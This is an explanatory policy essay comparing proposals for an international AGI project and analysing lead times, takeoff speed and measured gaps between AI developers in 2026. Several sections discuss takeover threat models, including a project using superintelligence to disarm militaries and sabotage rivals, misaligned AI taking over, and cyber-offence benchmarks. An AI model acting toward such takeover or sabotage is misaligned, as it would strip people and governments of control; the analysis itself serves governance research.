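# Proposals for a single international AGI project in a field of many developers

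## What the proposals would set up

Proposals for an international AGI project would have a group of countries build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, or decide together who may build it. AGI means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Researchers, think tanks and a few heads of AI companies have made such proposals, most of them since 2023, and nearly all borrow from one of three older organisations. CERN, founded in 1954, is a publicly funded physics laboratory whose member states pool money and expertise for work that none could do alone. Intelsat, founded in 1964, was an organisation of states that owned and ran a worldwide network of communications satellites until it was privatised in 2001. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear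 material to weapons.

The proposals differ on what counts as AGI, and Forethought, a research organisation, has used two definitions. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) defines AGI as a system that can match the best people in practically every kind of mental work that matters to the economy. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) also requires the system to do the work more cheaply than the people who do it now, at every level of expertise. A system that could do any desk job, but at ten times the wage, would be AGI by the 2025 definition and not by the 2026 one. In a treaty, the definition could affect legal deadlines. The draft treaty attached to the 2026 note gives member states five years from the arrival of AGI, or until 2045 if that comes sooner, to replace their interim agreement with a permanent one, and lets an expert committee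 rule on whether AGI has arrived.

### How a frontier model is made and released

The AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A new network's weights are close to random, so its output is useless until it is trained. During training, thousands of specialised chips in a data centre run the network over vast amounts of text and other data, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights to make the next outputs slightly better. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and computing power as the technical inputs to this process, and adds the skilled people who combine them. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). After the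 main run, developers usually train the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest reached so far.

The developer then has a file of weights and must decide who can use it and how. Many leading companies keep the file on their own servers, run the model there and sell access over the internet. This lets them watch for misuse, refuse requests and withdraw the model. Other developers publish the weights for download. Anyone with enough chips can run such an open-weight model, alter it with more training and pass it on, and nobody can recall the copies. Even when the weights are private, a competitor can copy some of the model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, which is called distillation.

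Most proposals for control start from the chips. Sastry and colleagues explain that large clusters of AI chips are easy to detect, officials can count the chips, sellers can withhold them, and only a handful of firms can make them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. A rule can therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer needs a licence or may not train at all. Regulators care about what a model can do, and the threshold is only a stand-in for that. As researchers find better methods, a given amount of compute produces more capability each year (rising algorithmic efficiency), so models trained below the threshold will eventually be more capable than those it covered when it was written.

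### Three designs

Two questions sort the proposals better than their names do. Would the international body build AI itself? And could anyone else still do so?

An exclusive project builds AI, and its members forbid frontier development anywhere else. The clearest example is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" is also exclusive, but its ban is less strict for non-members. Member states agree not to train frontier models outside the project, while countries that don't join are offered trade and a share of the equity if they also stop.

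Hausenloy and colleagues argue that auditing an AI system once it exists, as many governance schemes do, is too late, because a system could quickly gain dangerous abilities while still in training. They conclude that someone must be able to abort a training run, and that development must therefore happen in one place under constant supervision. Their premise supports control before and during training, but the case for a single developer needs a further argument, since a regulator could in principle hold the same power to stop a run in several companies' data centres.

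A joint laboratory can also be non-exclusive, working alongside private developers and leaving them free to carry on. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Center for Future Generations, describes a European institution of this kind, with large computing resources and the task of building AI that people can trust. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", roughly the capable countries other than the United States and China, and argues that it could produce frontier models. The partnership would have to avoid falling behind, because it is meant to protect its members' sovereignty, whereas the designers of the Consortium want to prevent a catastrophe and would be content for it to build slowly or stop.

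*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that each country regulate its own frontier developers and that an International AI Agency harmonise and monitor the national regimes. The agency would be an inspectorate and would not build AI itself. The national rules could include risk assessments and approval before training, reports on how data centres are used, and a further check before release. Because some of these rules would apply before training, they would answer at least part of the objection that audits come too late. An agency like this would forbid particular conduct, such as an unapproved training run, and would not need to restrict frontier work to a single developer.

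| Design | Does the body build AI? | May others build frontier models? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive project | Yes | No | Multinational AGI Consortium; Intelsat for AGI |
| Non-exclusive project | Yes | Yes | European "CERN for AI"; bridge-power partnership |
| Inspectorate | No | Yes, under common rules | "IAEA for AI" |

The designs can be combined. Inspectors can work well without a joint project, but an exclusive project is hard to imagine without inspection, because states that ban outside training need some way to find out whether the others are keeping the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues compare the checking their Consortium would need to what an "IAEA for AI" would do. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an advocacy organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published a design that includes both a single facility for frontier training and an inspectorate from the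 start. The inspectorate would have leverage over governments because only countries committed to verifiable rules could import large numbers of chips.

### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

"CERN for AI" is the most popular name for these ideas and the least informative. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of mainstream AI research, first suggested it publicly at a summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). In a New York Times article reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat, Marcus complained that university laboratories were too small for the big problems and corporate ones too focused on things like advertising, and he called for an international mission to teach machines to read. He considered OpenAI, which then had about 50 people, tiny compared with CERN. Stix (2021), surveying European AI policy, traced the call to Marcus alone,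 although CLAIRE, a European research network, dates its own use of the phrase to 2018 in *CERN for AI*.

The idea spread in 2023. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the UN Secretary-General discussed a body modelled on the IAEA that year, and Ian Hogarth, the chair of the British government's AI taskforce, had already suggested one modelled on CERN. Marcus was pleased to see his proposals "starting to get traction". Hausenloy and colleagues published their Consortium in October. On 18 July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen included the European version in her guidelines for the next European Commission, and Center for Future Generations' *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024) announced a detailed plan seven weeks later. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argued for a much more sweeping project under the same name in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*.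 Forethought's report on Intelsat followed in March 2025 and the bridge-power blueprint in November. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would back a pause if every other big developer agreed to one. He said "I think so", and that it had always been his dream for the field to collaborate scientifically as AGI came close. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces these remarks under the heading of a CERN for AI.

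By then the phrase covered many different kinds of institution. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use it. GCSP's announcement of a debate on the subject lists most of the design as still open, including whether to fund frontier model training, socially useful applications, or basic and safety research, whether to have one site or a network, and who should take part. The versions below range from a shared facility for academics to the end of independent frontier development.

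| Who uses the label | What the body would do | What happens to other developers |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | Provide publicly owned infrastructure for AI research | They carry on as before |
| Chatham House | Study safety, without necessarily building AI systems of its own | They give its researchers access to their models |
| Center for Future Generations | Build trustworthy AI in Europe | They work alongside it, as rivals or partners |
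| Brundage | Run a single civilian development effort for many countries and companies | They pool their resources in it |
| Future of Life Institute | Hold frontier training runs in one facility | Their frontier training moves there |

Chatham House's version fits none of the three designs, because it would not have to build frontier models or restrict anyone. This is also a weakness, since such a body would probably not control the most capable systems and so would depend on companies for information about them.

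Some people who use the label "CERN for AI" think it has been applied too loosely. The EU's InvestAI programme, which puts public money into European AI, has relied on the comparison with CERN. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that none of the Commission's initiatives contains a CERN for AI. It attributes CERN's success to a founding treaty, purely public funding, and a governing council on which each country has one scientific and one political delegate. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises a viewpoint in which Holger Hoos, a computer scientist in Aachen, and his colleague Morten Irgens make a similar complaint. They want a single research centre and think that funding scattered computing facilities is no substitute.

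The real CERN also lends less support to an exclusive project than the name "CERN for AI" suggests. Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as a collaboration that keeps control of a technology by concentrating the equipment in one place. That is true of the Large Hadron Collider, but others don't have one because it is too expensive. No treaty forbids a country to build its own collider, and Fermilab in the United States competed with CERN in the search for the Higgs boson. A government that joins a "CERN for AI" based on the physics precedent has agreed to share costs, but not to shut down its companies' laboratories, which the most ambitious proposals under that name would require.

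### The assumption of one decisive project

The proposals differ greatly in how much they depend on a single project reaching AGI first and staying ahead. Forethought's 2026 note, which its author describes as tentative work in progress, attributes most of the benefit of an international project to a monopoly on AGI development and a safeguard against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. The monopoly could be short, but it would let the project slow down at a dangerous stage without a competitor overtaking it, and a pause of even a few months at that stage might be very valuable. Without the monopoly, much of the case for the exclusive design disappears, while the costs acknowledged in the note, such as concentrated power and slower innovation, could remain.

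A non-exclusive laboratory might be worthwhile as a public research centre or a second supplier even if it never led the field, but it could hardly guide the arrival of AGI while trailing other developers. An inspectorate does not need a leading project, but its work gets harder with each additional developer because there are more data centres to inspect.

In 2026, many companies release improved models every few months, and open-weight models trail the leaders by months. The field does not look much like a race with a single finish line. This raises the question of which of these designs need one decisive project, and what happens to them without one.

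## Why one project might decide the outcome

The exclusive designs rest on the idea that the first project to build AGI could end up with power over everyone else. The usual version of this idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority in technology and other resources large enough to let one project take over the world. A project with this advantage might never use it, for moral reasons or out of caution, or might try to use it and fail, but everyone else would still depend on its decision. If some project will be in that position, there is an obvious case for putting many governments in charge of it.

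### The lead and the takeoff

Whether a project can get that far ahead depends on its lead, L, and on T, the time it needs to go from rough parity with its rivals to dominance. L is how much sooner the first project reaches a given level of capability than the second. If L is longer than T, the first project reaches dominance alone. Much of T is takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, but T also includes the time it takes to turn superhuman AI into power over other people. Bostrom reasoned that if takeoff lasts hours or days, two projects are unlikely to be going through it at once, whereas if it lasts decades, several could be. For takeoffs of intermediate length, he thought either outcome was possible.

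Suppose the leading project is 4 months ahead (L). If the transition takes 3 years (T), the second project begins it when the leader is a ninth of the way through, and has only 4 months left when the leader finishes. By then the rival, and any governments that dislike where things are heading, have had almost three years to respond. If T is 2 months, the leader finishes two months before the second project starts, and could use that time to prevent it from starting.

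This condition is stricter than necessary, though. A country with sufficiently better weapons can defeat an enemy that has also begun to arm. Similarly, one project might dominate even when T is much longer than L, and the debate over gradual takeoff is largely about that possibility.

### Why gradual progress doesn't settle it

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a well-known case for a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at something valuable, someone will probably have built one that is a bit worse at it, because many people are trying and the slightly worse system is already worth a lot. By the same reasoning, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is brilliant at it. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles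 within a single year. The first AGI would then arrive in an economy already changed by weaker AI systems, and other systems would be nearly as capable.

People who expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities often point out that humans have far more power over the world than chimpanzees, even though their brains are fairly similar. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so when those abilities became useful, there were many easy improvements left to find. AI developers select for useful abilities all the time, which should leave fewer easy improvements of this kind. The reply seems good, but it addresses only how smooth progress will be, not how far apart two developers on the same smooth curve will be.

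In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) took up that second question and thought that one project could pull away from its rivals. He disagreed with a view he had often heard, whose holders tended to cite Christiano. They expected AI to spread like the Industrial Revolution, through trade and theft among many projects. Rivals would always be only slightly weaker than the frontrunner, and coalitions would form to hold it in check.

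Some arithmetic shows why he might be right. Suppose the leader's capability doubles at a steady rate, with no sudden jumps, and a rival follows the same curve 4 months behind. If capability doubles every 6 months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power 4/6, or about 1.6. If it doubles every month, the same lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 16.

This arithmetic is only an illustration. There is no unit for measuring a doubling of capability. Capability also differs from power, since a system 16 times better at research doesn't give its developer 16 times as many soldiers or factories. The arithmetic also assumes that the rival stays 4 months behind however fast the field moves, but followers speed up too.

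Kokotajlo's argument failed on this last point, as he explained around January 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He first gave an improved version of it. For much of history, a 30-year lead in technology was probably not enough to conquer the world, but during and after the Industrial Revolution it plausibly was. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, and a gradual takeoff resembles the Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100 times faster, then a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. Leads of that size are fairly common, and the leader could maintain its lead by keeping its discoveries secret.

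He confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. In his toy model, projects discover ideas, and each project's pace is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. If every project hoards everything, the leader's advantage in ideas grows, but its lead in time stays fixed, like the gap in seconds between two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway one after the other. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public discoveries, which advance every project equally, its lead in time shrinks. When the whole field innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secrets to stay as many months ahead, so a 4-month lead that rests on a fixed stock of secrets falls to 12 days.

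Put back into the doubling example, the correction can cancel the whole effect:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage if it stays 4 months ahead | Leader's advantage if it only keeps the same stock of secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 1.6 times (4 months ahead) |
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 1.6 times (2 months ahead) |
| 1 month | 16 times | 1.6 times (20 days ahead) |

Which column is more accurate depends on where the speed-up comes from. If a company's unreleased models do research that only the company sees, faster progress widens the gap. If the gains come from methods that soon spread through papers, departing employees or distillation, the gap in capability hardly changes and the lead in time shrinks sharply.

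Some recent evidence suggests that advances spread from one developer to another. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared companies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and for a while it pulled ahead. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and it caught up. On nostalgebraist's reading, both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning (further training in which a model earns rewards for good results), but Anthropic got it about a year later.

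METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, explains Anthropic's speed-up differently. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase probably comes from AI helping with the research. That kind of acceleration would be private, so it would preserve a lead. Outsiders can't easily check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

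Kokotajlo gave up the argument but still thought that if a single corporation did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. In the discussion below the review, a commenter suggested that leaks and spying depend on people and so might not speed up as much as research, which would make hoarding easier than in the past. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a factor but wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

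He also found that he and Christiano disagreed less than he had thought. Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and easily win a war, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted only that smaller bodies, such as companies, could do this. An exclusive international project would be much more like a major power than a company, and it would do far more than 30% of the world's frontier research, since that is the purpose of the ban. The argument that gradual progress protects us from a single dominant project is therefore weakest for the kind of project these designs would create.

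### The first project as a world government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher there, considers what might happen once a company, country or coalition builds AGI. One possible outcome is "not much": bottlenecks are severe, competitors soon catch up, real-world effects come slowly and governments cope well. Misaligned AI might take over instead, or the world might coordinate a response. MacAskill focuses on another possibility, that the first project becomes a de facto world government without anyone having planned it.

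The argument assumes that developers can make AGI do what they intend. By default, the project's governing board would decide what that is, and so would control the project's AGI and every later system that AGI helps to build. If there is also a large enough intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, the project would soon have superintelligence while nobody else did. MacAskill's examples of what it might then do include automating more than 99% of the economy, quickly building an army, disarming other military powers without bloodshed and sabotaging rival projects. He calls this speculative. The project itself would decide whether to hand power back, for instance by publishing its models.

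According to MacAskill's note, how likely one project is to decide the outcome depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it can continue and how much of it the project can carry out without outside help. In terms of the earlier condition, speed shortens T, and independence helps the leader keep L. MacAskill says that nobody knows how any of these will go, and claims only that we can't rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated explosion. That is a good reason to plan for one, but a weaker reason to build an institution that makes sense only if it happens.

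Who runs the project also affects whether it could dominate everyone else. MacAskill considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. No one inside the country can do that to a government project, but foreign countries could threaten war, or withhold parts that chip factories need, unless they got access to the model's weights. A consortium of governments is harder to stop with such threats, since it would have more military power, fewer potential enemies and perhaps the entire chip supply chain among its members. Adding countries therefore makes it more likely that the project could dominate those outside it.

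MacAskill favours a multilateral project in this scenario anyway, because he thinks the greater danger is autocracy inside the project. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), the forum version of the note, gives a deliberately simple model. The model assumes a 20% chance, at any given time, that the leader of a democracy would try to turn the project into an autocracy. The risk is then 20% with one leader in charge, but 0.16% (0.2 to the fourth power) if four leaders would have to conspire.

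The second figure holds only if the leaders' inclinations are independent and none of them can act without the others. Authoritarian movements tend to spread across borders, and a country that hosts the data centres might be able to seize them alone, in which case the risk is back at 20%. A critic replying to the post objected that democracies have never faced a test in which elected officials could seize so much power so quickly. Involving more countries probably makes a coup harder, but how much harder depends on where the chips, weights and guards are.

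In the note, MacAskill argues only that if the first project might become a world government, a coalition of democracies should preferably run it under a temporary arrangement, and countries outside should get large benefits and credible promises that it will respect their sovereignty. He doesn't argue that such a project is desirable all things considered. An advocate of an exclusive project must also show that it is, and must account for the possibility that competitors soon catch up.

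### The acceleration of 2026

A lead of a few months looks much less important if T is years long than if T is a few months. In November 2026 new data raised the possibility that T is getting shorter.

The data concern pretraining, the main training run, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a line with one bend to the figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that,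 seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend show the loss falling four to ten times as fast as before.

On the crudest assumption, T shrinks in proportion to the speedup, so 3 years at the old pace become 5 months at the new one, and a 4-month lead would fall just short. At a tenfold speedup, the top of METR's range, T would be 3.6 months and the leader would get there alone. The uncertainty in a single curve fit is therefore enough to change the conclusion.

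But there are good reasons not to read the number this way. One is that a model's loss can be a poor guide to its capability. Kaplan (2026), the chief scientist of Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan also published figures for OpenAI's models, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149).

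Measures of loss and measures of capability show progress speeding up at different times. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress on three of four capability measures sped up two- to threefold when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss was hardly moving at the time. The loss began to fall fast in early 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a matching acceleration. Three METR researchers have hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, for instance by reasoning at greater length, and that this can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss.

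The sevenfold figure may also be a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, complains that METR left out what should have been the default explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computing power available. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, which fits this account. OpenAI also credits most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though it adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was smaller, partly because its earlier progress had not stalled. If catching up explains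 most of OpenAI's acceleration, its loss should fall more slowly once it has used up its backlog of research.

Other companies were also making progress. Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft's result on the same test, 0.819, which Microsoft considers in the same range as that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So even if one company's acceleration were real and lasting, it would shorten T for the leader while rivals gained on it, and L could shrink too.

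One part of OpenAI's account does point towards a short T. The company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and then one upgrade brought a rush of solutions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks something similar is plausible in AI research and could conceivably begin as soon as 2027. In that case, loss could fall smoothly while the models' abilities rose suddenly. Christiano expects a slightly worse predecessor, but it would give rivals little warning if it was only one release older.

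### Bottlenecks outside software

People who expect T to stay long mostly accept that AI software can improve quickly, but they doubt that software alone can make one project dominant.

Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the usual test for whether software progress could accelerate without extra chips. The test uses *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort that produces it. Suppose that AI does all the research, so more efficient algorithms allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of the total research done so far multiplies efficiency, and therefore the workforce, by 2.8. The next doubling requires twice as much work, so it takes about 0.7 times as long, and the one after that is shorter again. If *r* is 0.7, the workforce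 grows only 1.6 times while the work doubles, so each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows. In Davidson's chart, when *r* is above the threshold of 1, software improves sharply within 5 to 8 months of full automation.

Estimates of *r* may be too high, however, because some methods help only in large training runs. Companies were adding chips every year, which made their new methods look better than they would have on the old number of chips. During a software-only explosion, the number of chips would hardly change. In Davidson's made-up example, a year's new algorithms look about 3 times as efficient in a larger run but only 2.5 times as efficient at the previous year's scale. He concludes that the correction is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

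Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a more empirical objection. Forecasts of an imminent takeoff often extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI can complete on benchmarks. Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that real research is far messier, and that AI reliably finishes only much shorter tasks there. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success also grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, and the objection mainly shows that full automation of research may be further off than benchmarks suggest. It is weaker evidence about how long T would be once automation arrived.

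Even after a complete software explosion, the project would still need chips, electricity, factories and laboratories. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested half of the world's output as a rough ceiling on what a takeover would require, since a project with more than that could presumably take over by brute force. If the rest of the world stood still, a group that started with 1% would have to grow 99-fold to reach half, which takes between six and seven doublings. That would take about seven months if its output doubled every month. If it doubled every year, which would still be extraordinary for a large economy, it would take more than six years, and a rival four months behind would have all that time to catch up or find allies.

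That calculation applies to conquest through economic growth, and there may be quicker ways. Kokotajlo had in mind a company that gains control of the US government through lobbying and activism, with the help of advanced technology, rather than through war. He pointed out that small groups have often taken control of much larger ones. The need to build factories would not slow this down much, though courts, voters and security services might. Physical bottlenecks therefore make a long T more likely but do not guarantee it.

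An older forecast by Davidson, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, falls between these views. Davidson expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do them all, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. A 4-month lead is a twelfth of that four-year period. But if rivals stay roughly level until AI can do every job, only the final stage matters. That stage lasts at most a year, so a 4-month lead is at least a third of it.

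An exclusive project would not need a natural lead, because its members' ban is meant to create one. But the ban has to last at least as long as T. If T is short, the ban can be brief, but the project has to be at the frontier when it begins. If T is long, the ban must hold for years against companies and countries that would profit from breaking it, when nobody was about to win outright anyway.

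Governments that want to slow down face the same uncertainty. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow AI development only as much as their lead over authoritarian countries allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them seemed to have a clear answer.

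## How close together AI developers are

Several groups have measured how large the leads between developers are. The basic method is to take the test score of a follower's model and count the days between a leader's first release of a model with that score and the follower's release.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December, Moonshot was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

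A lag therefore grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better, so a figure from release day shows the lag at its smallest. The figure also measures only past progress. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points on 3 December, and we can't predict from these dates how long Moonshot will take to reach that score.

Epoch AI avoids the release-day problem by averaging the gap over many days. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better. The average gap was 4 months, or 8 points on the index. In October 2025, Epoch had found an average gap of 3 months, or about 7 points, over a period of almost three years.

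The 4-month figure depends on what counts as catching up. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to 6 months. The longer figure fits the rest of the data better, since Epoch found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a rise of 8 points takes almost 7 months.

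### Who is near the frontier

Epoch's scores also show how close the leading companies are to one another. These are some of the strongest models it had scored by late May 2026:

| Developer | Country of parent company | Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 |
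| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 20 April | 150.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 149.9 |

Meta's Muse Spark scored slightly lower than models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released on 5 February, which put Meta about two months behind. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 came out eight weeks after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored about the same. Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI took it with GPT-5.2 in December. Google regained it in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI passed Google two weeks later with GPT-5.4 Pro. Some of these scores differ by less than one point, and each has a margin of error of several points, so the order of the American companies is uncertain.

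Later in 2026, Anthropic was the first to reach several new levels on the index that Raschka used, but it didn't lead on every test. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 87.3% on a test of command-line work, compared with 85.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

DeepSeek and Amazon bring the total to at least nine developers that released a model in 2026 within about eight months of the frontier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese company DeepSeek about 8 months behind in spring 2026. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and Raschka calculates that it was 175 days behind. xAI, which has more computing power than almost any other developer, is probably the tenth. All of these developers belong to American or Chinese companies.

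### Why the estimates differ

Published lags for open-weight models run from a few weeks to ten months. Much of that spread comes from the choice of test, as the results for a single model show. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and three organisations compared it with older closed models: Z.ai itself, CAISI in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the UK's AI Security Institute in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

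| Tests | Run by | GLM-5.2 performed about as well as | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Z.ai | A model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| Short hacking tasks | AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks | CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| General capability | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks | AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which test separate skills such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher. The simulated attacks are harder because the model has to keep going by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was further behind on the simulated attacks than on the short tasks, but AISI considers that result weaker evidence because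 it has only a few such networks.

Developers' own results give the shortest lags. DeepSeek's figures suggested that its V4 Pro model was 2 months behind the frontier, whereas CAISI found a lag of 8 months. CAISI uses a method from educational testing that assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then finds the values of θ and δ that best explain all the results. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro about 800, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

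A gap of that size is hard to see on easy tests. On a well-known set of graduate science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, and their scores on each of the three mathematics tests were at most three points apart. On PortBench, where models must rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers can't train on its questions or tune their models to it.

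An analysis of 17 benchmarks found the same pattern more widely. It compared the dates when a closed model and an open-weight model first passed each score on each benchmark. The open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, most likely because their developers tune more heavily to public tests. Private testers also tend to run open-weight models through outside hosting firms, whose mistakes can make a model look worse than it is. But faulty hosting can't explain the whole gap, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers, reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the set-up, and still found a lag of 8 months.

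Hacking results vary just as much. In August 2026 Z.ai reported that its next model, GLM-5.3, had scored 84.5% on a public benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Epoch's index, which combines many hacking tests, placed the same model 6 to 7 months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Lyptus Research measured the length of the hacking tasks models can complete and found a lag of 5.7 months, The Decoder reports. A fair range seems to be 4 to 8 months for general capability and 4 to 7 months for hacking. The lower ends rely on public tests or a lenient definition of catching up.

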